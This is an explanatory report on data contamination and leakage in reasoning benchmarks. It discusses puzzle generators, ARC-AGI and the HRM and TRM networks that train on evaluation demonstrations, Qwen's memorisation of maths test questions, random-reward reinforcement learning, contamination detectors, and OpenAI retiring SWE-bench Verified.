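This calculation rules out exact copies, but a model can also benefit from training on similar problems. There are 8.1 × 10<sup>11</sup> ordered pairs of six-digit numbers to multiply. A model trained on 100,000 of them has seen about one in 8 million, yet it can learn to multiply digit by digit and carry, which works for all the other pairs.

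Puzzles from one generator usually share rules, instruction wording and answer format. Many generators also build hard problems out of easier ones. Zeng and colleagues designed theirs so that anyone who can solve a harder problem can also solve an easier one of the same kind. In their sorting task, for example, a model that can sort eleven numbers can also sort ten.

A large count can also include many versions of the same problem. Srivastava and colleagues vary their sudoku puzzles partly by swapping digits. The nine digits can be rearranged in 362,880 ways, so a single puzzle has that many versions, all solved by the same deductions. These versions are semantic duplicates, so the number of puzzles that need different reasoning is much smaller than the total.

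A model can learn the quirks of the program that checks its answers. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) corrects several faults in Enigmata, including a checker that accepted only one stored solution for two kinds of puzzle, although others were valid. A model trained with that checker might learn which solution the generator tends to store. If the test used the same checker, the model's score on new puzzles would then rise even without any improvement in its ability to solve them.

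Srivastava and colleagues say their safeguard addresses only the memorising of exact instances. They regard learning a general strategy from similar problems as genuine learning, which their benchmark is meant to measure. Nwadike and colleagues are more sceptical of practising on similar problems and liken its effect to "muscle memory". Both views predict high scores on new puzzles from a familiar generator, so those scores can't show which is right. A held-out category is more informative, because a strategy that works only for one kind of puzzle won't help with another.

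### When held-out categories have relatives in training

A held-out category can closely resemble one used in training. Zeng and colleagues chose their 50 test generators at random, and some are similar to generators among the 256 used for training. The test set includes Skyscraper, in which the solver fills a grid with building heights using clues about how many buildings are visible from each edge. The training set includes a version whose clues give the total height of the visible buildings. The training and test sets also contain different versions of Countdown, in which the solver combines numbers to reach a target.

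These relatives make the gap look smaller than it is, because the model has trained on nearly the same task as some of the held-out ones. Suppose 10 of the 50 test generators had a close relative in training, and the model's score rose 20 points on each of those and 5 points on each of the other 40. The average gain would be 8 points, although the gain on unfamiliar puzzles was 5.

The relatives of Skyscraper and Countdown also complicate the finding about variety, because they appear only in the set of 256 training generators and not in the sets of 1, 4 and 16. A larger set is more likely to contain a relative of any given test puzzle, so some of the improvement on held-out generators may come from closer matches and some from reasoning that applies more widely.

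Enigmata has similar pairs. *SAT-RL* (2026) lists the eight puzzle and the fifteen puzzle as separate Enigmata test tasks, although they are the same sliding-tile game on different-sized boards. Holding out one while training on the other would mostly test whether the model can handle a different board size. The overlap between language tasks is less obvious. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are partly subjective, and note that a test for toxic language can be rewritten as an inference question.

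One remedy is to group generators that share their main rules before splitting them into training and test sets, as Aggarwal and colleagues did with individual computer tasks. Both versions of Skyscraper would then go into the same set.

Researchers can't group tasks by every skill they share, however. So many logic puzzles rely on elimination that grouping them all would leave few categories to compare. It would also exclude transfer that a reasoning benchmark is supposed to detect, such as applying elimination learned from sudoku to zebra puzzles.

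Testing at several distances from the training data is more practical. For example, a model trained on Skyscraper puzzles could be tested on new ones, then on the version with total heights, then on other grid puzzles, and finally on logic questions in prose. If its gain disappeared at the second step, the model had probably learned one set of rules. A gain that lasted through the grid puzzles but not the prose questions would suggest that it had learned a skill or format specific to grids.

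Researchers can also estimate how much a particular related task contributes to a model's score. They would train one model with the total-height version of Skyscraper and another with an equal number of unrelated puzzles in its place, then compare the two models' scores on ordinary Skyscraper.

Unequal difficulty needs a different remedy, which is to swap the trained and held-out groups. Researchers divide the categories into two groups, train model A on the first and model B on the second, and test both models on everything. In this invented example, model A has the same gains as in the opening calculation:

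| | Gain on group 1 | Gain on group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, trained on group 1 | 30 | 6 |
| Model B, trained on group 2 | 12 | 16 |

Training on a group adds 18 points to the score on group 1 (30 − 12) and 10 points to the score on group 2 (16 − 6), an average of 14. Both models are tested on the same items, so this comparison doesn't depend on the two groups being equally hard. Model A's results alone suggest a larger gap of 24 points (30 − 6). The extra 10 points arose because group 1 was easier to improve or because group 2 provided more useful general practice.

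## What if training includes the worked examples of the test puzzles themselves?

Each ARC-AGI puzzle is supposed to have its own rule, so the benchmark has no categories like "zebra puzzles" for researchers to hold out. But every puzzle comes with worked examples, and a developer can train on those without seeing the answer to the test question. Two small networks from 2025 were trained on such examples, and their scores can be interpreted in two quite different ways.

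François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in 2019 as a test of solving unfamiliar problems. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a task as a set of demonstration pairs, typically two to five, and one or more test inputs. Each demonstration shows a grid of coloured cells before and after some unstated change. The solver has to work out the rule and produce a fully correct output grid for each test input in at most two attempts. The first version, ARC-AGI-1, has 400 public training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks and two hidden sets of 100 tasks each. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, calls one hidden set "semi-private" because it uses those tasks to test commercial models over the internet, where they could leak.

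Suppose a task's rule is to flip the grid left to right and turn every red cell blue. With three demonstration pairs and one test pair, the task has eight different grids. A filter that compares grids finds no match between the demonstrations and the test pair, yet a model that has learned the rule from the demonstrations can solve the test. It is therefore natural to filter by task instead of by grid. Chollet and colleagues used a similar idea of identity when they chose tasks for the second version, ARC-AGI-2, where reviewers counted two tasks as redundant if one program would probably solve both.

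The pairs in an ARC task are related like recordings from one patient, but a solver is supposed to use the demonstration pairs, while a diagnostic algorithm shouldn't recognise the patient. The dispute is about using the demonstrations during training.

### Learning a vector for each puzzle

A language model usually gets the demonstrations in its prompt. Its weights $\theta$ are already fixed, and it computes an answer $\hat{y}$ from the test input $x$ and the $k$ demonstrations:

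$$\hat{y} = f_\theta\big(x,\ (x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_k, y_k)\big)$$

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, took another approach. Their network, HRM, has 27 million parameters and starts from random weights. At test time it receives the test input and an identifier $p$ for the puzzle, but no demonstrations:

$$\hat{y} = f_\theta(x,\ e_p)$$

Here $e_p$ is a vector, a list of numbers that the network learned for that puzzle during training. Whatever the network knows about the puzzle's rule has to come through this vector. The procedure has four steps:

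1. The researchers collect the demonstration pairs of the 400 evaluation tasks, and both the demonstration and test pairs of the 400 training tasks. They also add 160 tasks from ConceptARC, a related collection that groups variants of tasks by concept, as *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes it.
2. They make up to 1,000 altered copies of each task by rotating, flipping, shifting and recolouring the grids.
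3. Each altered copy gets its own identifier, which combines the task's hash (a short code that names the task) with a code for the alteration. The network learns the vectors and its weights together, by predicting outputs from inputs.
4. For each test input, the network solves 1,000 altered versions. The program reverses the alterations and submits the two most common answers.

In the example above, the network would train on three pairs under one identifier, and the vector for that identifier would come to represent "flip and recolour". Together, the vectors can contain more numbers than the network itself. With 960 tasks and 1,000 copies of each, there are 960,000 identifiers. If each vector has 512 numbers, the width of the network, the table of vectors holds about 490 million numbers.

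Wang and colleagues report that HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's language model o3-mini-high. They emphasise that HRM needed only about 1,000 training examples and no pre-training. They do state in their evaluation details that the training data included the evaluation tasks' demonstrations.

### ARC Prize's tests

The HRM score drew so much attention that ARC Prize ran its own experiments and published the results in August 2025 as *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The report gives the original score as 41%, slightly above the figure in the HRM paper.

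| Tasks in training | Test tasks | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training, ConceptARC and evaluation tasks (960) | 400 public evaluation tasks | 41 |
| Includes the hidden tasks' demonstrations | 100 semi-private tasks | 32 |
| Evaluation tasks only (400) | 400 public evaluation tasks | 31 |

The network works only with identifiers that were in its training data, so ARC Prize could not test an already trained model on hidden tasks. It had to train the network in each run as well as test it, and the semi-private run took more than nine hours. The 32% therefore measures how well the whole procedure works on tasks its designers had never seen.

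ARC Prize considers the 9-point drop to be on the high side of normal variation and says that the score of a method overfitted to the public tasks might have fallen to 10% or less. The public and hidden sets may also differ in difficulty. With 100 hidden tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so chance could explain much of the drop. HRM scored 2% on the much harder ARC-AGI-2.

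Removing 560 of the 960 tasks lowered the score by only 10 points, to 31%, so most of the score came from training on the evaluation tasks' own demonstrations. Even this run allowed some learning across tasks, because the network trained on all 400 evaluation tasks at once. ARC Prize wanted to train a separate network on each task but did not have time. It guesses that the score would then be close to the 21% of CompressARC, which works this way. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes CompressARC as a network of 76,000 parameters that starts from random weights for every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes.

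HRM can't be tested in the opposite way, by training on the other 560 tasks and testing on the evaluation tasks, because the evaluation tasks would have no learned vectors and the network would have no information about their rules.

A comparable experiment is possible with language models that read the demonstrations. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model that normally trains on each test task's demonstrations before answering. It averaged 28.96% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. Extra practice beforehand on public ARC tasks, including their answers, raised the average to 31.72%. When they removed the per-task training and the search for candidate answers, a single run scored 10.42%, even with a larger model choosing among the candidates. That run changed several things at once, but the drop was far larger than the gain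 from extra practice.

Training on artificial puzzles helped even less. Nguyen and Trinh trained the model mainly on 36,000 tasks from 72 puzzle-making programs. Its accuracy on new tasks from those programs rose from 5.8% to 61.7%, but it solved only 8 of 47 real ARC test inputs, down from 9. SynLogic training produced the same kind of gap between its own puzzles and maths.

### Taking the identifier away

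The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, keeps HRM's identifiers but has only 7 million parameters. Chollet and colleagues report that it scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested how much TRM depends on the identifiers. They ran a trained TRM released by ARC Prize on the 400 public evaluation tasks, and it solved 40% with the correct identifiers. They then replaced every identifier with a blank one in one run and with random wrong ones in another. Accuracy fell to zero both times, although the grids, the weights and the voting over 1,000 altered copies stayed the same.

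Any solver would fail without the demonstrations, so a score of zero doesn't prove that the network had memorised the answers. A person who sees only the test input can't know whether to flip it or recolour it. With a random identifier, TRM presumably applies some other puzzle's rule. The test shows that TRM gets its information about each rule from the identifier, whose meaning it could only have learned in training.

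Roye-Azar and colleagues nevertheless say that "evaluation IDs do not overlap with training IDs" and that the model is therefore not just memorising test answers. The IDs do not overlap if "training IDs" means those of ARC's 400 training tasks, since the 400 evaluation tasks are different tasks with different names, but they do overlap if it means all the IDs the network trained on. According to the model card for the released copy, *trm arc prize verification*, ARC Prize trained it with the official TRM code and recipe. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, confirm that networks of this kind train on the evaluation tasks' demonstrations.

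The network trained on the evaluation tasks' demonstrations, under those tasks' own identifiers, but not on their test answers. The experiment's result is further evidence that these identifiers were in the training data. If they had been absent, their vectors would have kept their starting values and carried no information about any rule, so the correct identifiers could not have raised accuracy from zero to 40%.

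Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that each vector acts as a key to a stored program, which the small network then runs. This is a hypothesis, because they did not examine the network's internal workings. They also found that TRM reached 38.25% after the first of its repeated processing steps and 40.5% after the last. That would make sense if the network had largely settled on each rule during training, leaving little to work out at test time.

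*Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) offers some evidence about what such vectors can express. Its method, for a different ARC network, first fits a new vector to an unfamiliar task's demonstrations, then optionally retrains the rest of the network. The resulting vectors matched the tasks' rules better than those from ordinary retraining. But in one test, a network had learned to move objects one cell and three cells to the right, and no vector the researchers tried could make it move them four. They think the network could not carry out a combination it had never practised. A vector may therefore select among changes a network has already learned to make, without being able to add a new one.

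### Leakage or learning at test time?

ARC Prize says HRM's training does not imply leakage, because it excludes the evaluation tasks' test pairs. Every solver receives the demonstrations, and training on them is common practice. Systems that retrain on each task's demonstrations won both the 2024 and 2025 competitions. On this view, HRM's entire training run is part of taking the test, and the 32% on hidden tasks is a fair score.

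The other reading starts from what the finished network can do, and HRM can do nothing with a task unless it has trained for that task. Chollet and colleagues intended every task to be one that no solver could train for beforehand. HRM also trains on the demonstrations of the whole test set together, so one test task can help with another, which is help that a solver given the tasks one at a time doesn't get. In *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, the official repository, ARC Prize says that the public evaluation tasks are for testing models "that have never seen these tasks before", which does not describe HRM or TRM.

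The 41% is a legitimate score for a training procedure that fits a network to a given list of tasks. It is not evidence that the trained network can infer the rule of a new puzzle, and it isn't directly comparable with the score of a language model that reads the demonstrations in its prompt.

A filter that matches by task would remove the evaluation tasks' demonstrations from the training data. HRM and TRM would then have no useful vectors for those tasks, so their scores should fall to about zero, as they did in the identifier test. A language model could still attempt every task, because the demonstrations would still be in its prompt. A filter that matches individual pairs would hardly affect either kind of model, because the test pairs differ from the demonstrations.

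Researchers can make the filter usable by separating general training from fitting to the test. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes a TRM that trained first for 48 hours on 1,280 public tasks and then briefly on the competition's hidden tasks. Before the second stage, it scored about 10% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, but the 1,280 tasks included the demonstrations from those evaluation tasks. Only the semi-private tasks tested whether it could adapt to new ones, and it scored 6.67% on them (8 of 120), according to Trelis' *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training*. A small recursive network can therefore learn some tasks that were missing from its general training, but it still has to train on their demonstrations.

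### What 2026 papers call this protocol

Shakhvalieva and colleagues call training on the test puzzles' worked examples the "transductive protocol". They explain that each demonstration pair becomes a separate training example, even when it belongs to an evaluation task, and that only the puzzle's learned vector links the demonstrations to the test input. In machine learning, transduction means making predictions for particular cases known in advance, without first building a general model for future cases.

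Shakhvalieva and colleagues also retrained several networks on the same data. HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 and TRM 44.6%, while their own design reached 59.5%. A network without recursion scored 33.5%. A plainer network can therefore achieve much of the performance that Wang and colleagues credited to HRM's architecture. ARC Prize similarly found that an ordinary transformer came within about 5 points of HRM.

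The word "transductive" has another meaning in ARC research. When ARC Prize calls HRM "purely transductive", it means the network produces the answer grid directly, whereas an "inductive" system writes a program that makes the grid. A language model can be transductive in this sense without having trained on any evaluation task, so readers can't infer from the word alone that a model trained on the test puzzles' demonstrations.

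Other descriptions are less explicit. Chollet and colleagues classify HRM and TRM as "zero-pretraining" methods and say that all their important task-specific training happens at test time. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2, and states that it uses the same training and test splits as TRM. Only a reader who knows TRM's recipe would realise from this that the training data includes the evaluation tasks' demonstrations.

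### Tasks shared by the two versions

A model can also train on ARC-AGI-1's test answers by accident, because the ARC-AGI-2 training set includes many ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. The official repository describes the set as a mix of ARC-AGI-1 tasks and new ones, but gives no breakdown.

Sources disagree about the set's size. The repository and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* page both give 1,000 tasks, whereas the *ARC Prize 2025* report by Chollet and colleagues gives 400, all imported from ARC-AGI-1. Nguyen and Trinh counted 1,000 in the released files, so 400 is probably a mistake.

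By one count, 767 of the 800 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks reappear in the ARC-AGI-2 training set. Only 400 of the 800 were training tasks in ARC-AGI-1, so at least 367 of the reused tasks were evaluation tasks. *Data Understanding*, a set of notes by a competitor, also says that the new training set has almost all the old tasks. Trelis removed the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks from the new set's 1,000 tasks and had 600 left. If that number is exact, the new set contains all 400 old training tasks, 367 old evaluation tasks and 233 new tasks.

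The ARC-AGI-2 training files include the answers to the test inputs. Training a model on the complete set therefore gives it the answers to at least 92% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks. Testing the model on those tasks then involves ordinary leakage, however one interprets the HRM score. Shakhvalieva and colleagues avoid this by keeping ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 separate.

Nguyen and Trinh found a smaller overlap in the other direction. Six of the 120 public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2 are ARC-AGI-1 tasks with one more demonstration. Those six tasks account for 5 percentage points of the score, which matters when a network like TRM scores 8%.

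Most of this overlap is easy to remove using task names. Each task has an eight-character hash, such as e3721c99, and the shared tasks kept theirs, so an identity filter that matches hashes will remove them. The best time to run the filter is before making altered copies, because afterwards the developer has to separate the task's hash from the code for the alteration, or the rotated and recoloured copies will stay.

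Comparing individual pairs is safer than comparing whole files, because most of the shared tasks have their demonstrations in a different order in the new version. To catch renamed tasks, a program can also convert every pair to a standard form, for example by trying all eight rotations and reflections, renumbering the colours in order of appearance, and keeping the version that comes first in a fixed ordering. Nguyen and Trinh ran a check of this kind on 12,000 artificial tasks and found no match with 19,721 existing ones.

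Neither method would recognise two tasks that apply the same rule to different grids. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of interactive environments, addresses this in its design by limiting the overlap between the mechanics of its public and private environments, to make practice on the public ones less useful for the official test.

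## Does filtering the fine-tuning data help if the base model has already seen the tasks?

All the filters described so far work on data that the developer can read. Most papers on reasoning models, however, use a base model that another organisation pre-trained on unpublished text. For example, the puzzle-generator studies described earlier mostly trained Alibaba's Qwen models. Filtering the fine-tuning data limits only what fine-tuning adds, so even if the researchers had deleted every zebra puzzle from their own training sets, the base model might still have seen thousands of them.

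Subtracting the base model's score removes the effect of earlier exposure only if that exposure raises the scores before and after fine-tuning equally. Several experiments suggest that fine-tuning helps the model use what it saw earlier, which would raise the score after fine-tuning more.

### Completing half-finished questions

Mingqi Wu, Zhihao Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for test questions that Qwen2.5 had memorised. They gave the model the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each question and counted how often it reproduced the rest exactly. They also checked whether its continuation contained the right answer to the full question.

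MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, includes a question about how many integers n greater than 1 make 2<sup>24</sup> a perfect nth power. Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, made up a different question.

The table gives results in per cent when the models saw the first 60% of each question:

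| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: question completed | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: right answer | Llama 3.1 8B: question completed | Llama 3.1 8B: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 43.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

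The two AIME rows make the best comparison, because they come from the same American competition one year apart. Qwen completed the text of six of the 30 problems from 2024 and none from 2025, which appeared after the model's release. It also solved four of the 2024 problems when given 40% of the text and four when given all of it. Its low answer score on LiveMathBench is weaker evidence, since it solved only 7% of those problems even with the full question.

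Qwen3, the next generation, gave similar results. Its 14-billion-parameter base model completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 questions. The test finds only text that a model can recite, so it can't detect training on paraphrased or similar problems.

### Rewards that carry no information

Researchers have found that reinforcement learning raised Qwen's maths scores even when the rewards were random. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must come from something the model already had, which no filter on the reinforcement learning data could remove.

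Mingqi Wu and colleagues repeated this experiment with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Random rewards, and rewards for a popular wrong answer, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 but barely improved Llama's score or lowered it.

Qwen's base model scored 72.2% on the plain questions, but 50.6% when the researchers wrapped each question in chat markers, which were unfamiliar to the model. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the model back to about 72%.

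To test Qwen on problems it could not have memorised, the researchers wrote a generator called RandomCalculation. It combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and their fractions, squares and cubes, into expressions that take 1 to 20 steps to calculate. Many answers are long decimals that a model rarely gets exactly right, so the researchers gave partial credit for coming close. For an output $a$ and a correct answer $b$, the reward is

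$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 200, an output of 200.4 earns about 0.80 and an output of 210 earns about 0.48.

They trained on 700 problems and tested on 300 others, first using five-step problems and then ten-step ones. Only correct rewards produced steady gains, raising Qwen's average reward above the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems that mostly disappeared on ten-step ones, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

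The researchers attribute the difference to GRPO's limit on how far an update can move a token's probability, which here is 20% in either direction. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the range is 0.4 to 0.6. Under random rewards, updates on average push the probability up if it falls below this range and down if it rises above it. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward push remains. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model is already confident about, including memorised answers.

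RandomCalculation is clean only in that its items are new. Any large pre-training corpus contains arithmetic, so the task category was familiar to Qwen. Qwen was also much worse at long calculations than at MATH-500, so its failure to gain from random rewards on RandomCalculation could be due to a lack of memorised answers or to a lack of skill.

### Contamination or existing skill?

Haoze Wu, Cheng Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, favour skill. They propose that random rewards help when a model is already good at a task, whether or not it has seen the test. They measure this strength by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c are correct, the estimate is

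$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With 2 correct answers in 16 attempts, pass@1 is 12.5% but pass@8 is 77%. A high pass@k means the model can often find the answer within k attempts, even if most of its attempts are wrong.

The two explanations make different predictions for a test that a model has not seen but can do well on. The researchers found such a test in the Operation questions of KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Neither Qwen nor Llama could complete a single truncated prompt from these questions, yet both had high pass@k. The table shows accuracy in per cent after training with different rewards. The "format" reward depends only on the layout of the answer.

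| Model and test | Before | Correct | Random | Incorrect | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 68.8 |
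| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Random rewards raised Qwen's Operation score by 26.4 points, so the effect does not require memorised test questions. Most of the argument rests on this one result. Llama gained 8.8 points on Operation with random rewards and 8.4 with the format reward, so it may have learned little except layout. Most of Qwen's gain on MATH-500 may also have come from learning layout. On the Counterfactual questions, which the researchers also class as a strong task without contamination, rewarding incorrect answers lowered both models' scores. Conversely, random rewards raised Qwen's SynLogic score by 8.7 points even though its pass@k there was low.

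The two accounts are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Memorising a benchmark is one way to become good at it, and GRPO's bias towards confident tokens would strengthen a practised skill as readily as a memorised answer. But the accounts lead to different advice for researchers who want to know whether a training method works. Mingqi Wu's implies that they should test it on new problems, while Haoze Wu's implies that they also need tasks the model does badly.

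Neither group could check for category overlap in pre-training. Qwen may be good at Operation questions because its pre-training data contained many similar ones, and the completion test would not detect this.

Haoze Wu and colleagues also trained models on a single SynLogic puzzle. Models that initially solved the puzzle in at least one of 16 attempts soon solved it reliably and improved on other puzzles of the same kind, but not on other kinds. If the base model already has some ability in a category, removing most of that category's examples from the fine-tuning data may therefore still leave enough to produce a gain.

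### Contaminating models on purpose

In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) studied models that had seen test questions in pre-training but not in fine-tuning. They took four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, and trained two versions of each on a further 25 billion tokens. For one version, they put five copies of the MBPP and GSM8K (school maths) test sets into the first 2 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned both versions in the same way on the benchmarks' separate training questions, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO.

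The contaminated models' scores jumped when they saw the test questions, but the advantage had almost vanished by the end of pre-training. Fine-tuning brought it back, although the fine-tuning data contained no test questions:

| Stage | Lead of contaminated models on GSM8K and MBPP | Lead on related tests, GSMPlus and HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| After pre-training | Close to zero | Close to zero |
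| After supervised fine-tuning | Mostly 2 to 4 points | Almost none |
| After GRPO | 2 to 4 points | Positive but smaller |

In a before-and-after comparison, this hidden advantage would appear to come from the fine-tuning. An audit of the base model's score alone would not have detected it either.

Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that supervised fine-tuning mainly brings out memorised answers, whereas GRPO turns some of the leaked material into more general ability. The evidence for the second half is thin. The makers of GSMPlus created it by editing GSM8K questions, so remembering the original solutions could help a model there too. HumanEval is more independent but has only 164 problems. If two models each score about 50%, the 95% margin of error for the difference between them is

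$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{164}} \approx 0.11,$$

or 11 points. For the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K it is 3.8 points, about the size of the largest gaps. This calculation treats the two scores as independent. Comparing the models question by question could narrow the margin, but neither calculation includes the variation between training runs.

The uncontaminated versions may also have seen some of GSM8K during pre-training. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes leakage of GSM8K into pre-training data as widely acknowledged. If so, the experiment measures only the effect of five more copies.

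### How much earlier exposure does reinforcement learning need?

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by training models of 100 million parameters from scratch. Their generator makes arithmetic problems in which some quantities depend on others. It can present the same calculation as a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school.

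Each model first trained on 10 billion tokens, which included problems with 2 to 20 operations in one story setting but only the simplest problems, with two operations, in the other. The researchers varied how common problems from the second setting were. Every model then received the same reinforcement learning on 200,000 examples with up to 20 operations, divided equally between the two settings.

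When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pre-training, what the models learned through reinforcement learning did not transfer to it. At 1%, the models learned to solve even 20-operation problems there. The researchers counted a problem as solved if at least one of 128 attempts had both the right answer and the right intermediate steps.

A likely reason is that a model with almost no exposure never finds a correct solution for the program to reward. With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts receive the same reward. A little practice on easy problems gives the model some correct solutions to learn from.

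Two developers could therefore use identical, carefully filtered reinforcement learning data and get very different results if only one of their base models was pre-trained on examples of the task category. Removing pre-training text that matches the hard test problems would leave the useful examples in place, because they are much easier problems in the same setting. The 1% threshold comes from tiny models and one generator, and may be quite different for a large model trained on varied text.

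Training after pre-training also affected what models could solve. In another experiment, models pre-trained on problems with up to 10 operations were then trained with reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14. The share they could solve within 128 attempts rose by as much as 42 percentage points on problems beyond their pre-training range. On problems within that range, reinforcement learning made first attempts correct more often but did not increase the share solved within 128 attempts.

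### What tests can detect without the training data

People who can't inspect the pre-training data can still look for signs that the model has seen a dataset. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called CoDeC, which measures how much probability the model gives each item in a dataset, first on its own and then after another item from the same dataset. The added item usually helps with unfamiliar data because it shows the model the style. If the model has already learned the dataset, the added item helps little and may disrupt what the model has memorised.

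The CoDeC score is the percentage of items for which the example lowers the model's confidence:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\log p(x_i \mid \text{example}) - \log p(x_i) < 0\big]$$

$\log p$ is the average over the tokens of item $x_i$. The researchers tested 13 models whose training data are known. CoDeC ranked a dataset from the training data above an unseen one 99.9% of the time, compared with 76% to 90% for three older methods. The seen datasets came from training corpora, while the unseen ones included recent news and benchmarks, so the two groups differed in more than exposure. To address this, the researchers fine-tuned four models on chosen datasets, which raised the score above 90% each time, including for datasets the models had not seen before.

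CoDeC also detects some training on related data. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on part of the MMLU knowledge test, its CoDeC scores were high on MMLU questions it had not seen but rose only slightly on other question-and-answer benchmarks. CoDeC may therefore detect training on data from one puzzle generator but miss training on the same category from another, although the experiments did not test this.

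A high score on the contamination test can't distinguish a model that saw the benchmark questions from one that saw only similar questions. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning and recommend comparing several models on the same dataset, because even unseen datasets can score as high as 60%. The test needs token probabilities, so it is mainly limited to models with public weights.

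Contamination is harder to detect in reinforcement learning than in pre-training or supervised fine-tuning. Those two stages directly raise the probability of the training text, and most detectors measure this. Reinforcement learning rewards answers the model wrote itself, so a test question can influence training without its text becoming more probable.

Tao and colleagues trained models with known test items in the reinforcement learning data and tried five existing detectors. On average, the detectors ranked a contaminated item above a clean one 42% to 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their own method, Self-Critique, has the model solve a problem again in a different way and measures whether its pattern of uncertainty stays the same. It reached 70% on a Qwen model and 64% on a DeepSeek model, which is better than guessing but too unreliable to show whether a particular item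 was in the data.

Two of their four tests used logic problems from generators, and the clean items were new problems of the same kinds. The detector therefore tested for exposure to particular items in models that had all been trained on the category. A negative result from such a test gives no evidence for or against category overlap.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Exposure during pre-training also affects the largest commercial models. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems it had created in 2024. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

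One reason was faulty tests. Software engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a specific function name that was not in the problem description, and others checked for features that the description did not include. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved only the other problems would score about 84%.

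The other reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Gemini reproduced both for one task when given only the task's identifier. OpenAI published examples but no count of affected tasks, so its findings do not show how many points contamination added to scores.

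The faulty tests helped reveal the contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. One, from the web framework Django, required an "edit_only" parameter that the description did not specify. The model's reasoning included the detail, found in Django's release notes, that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

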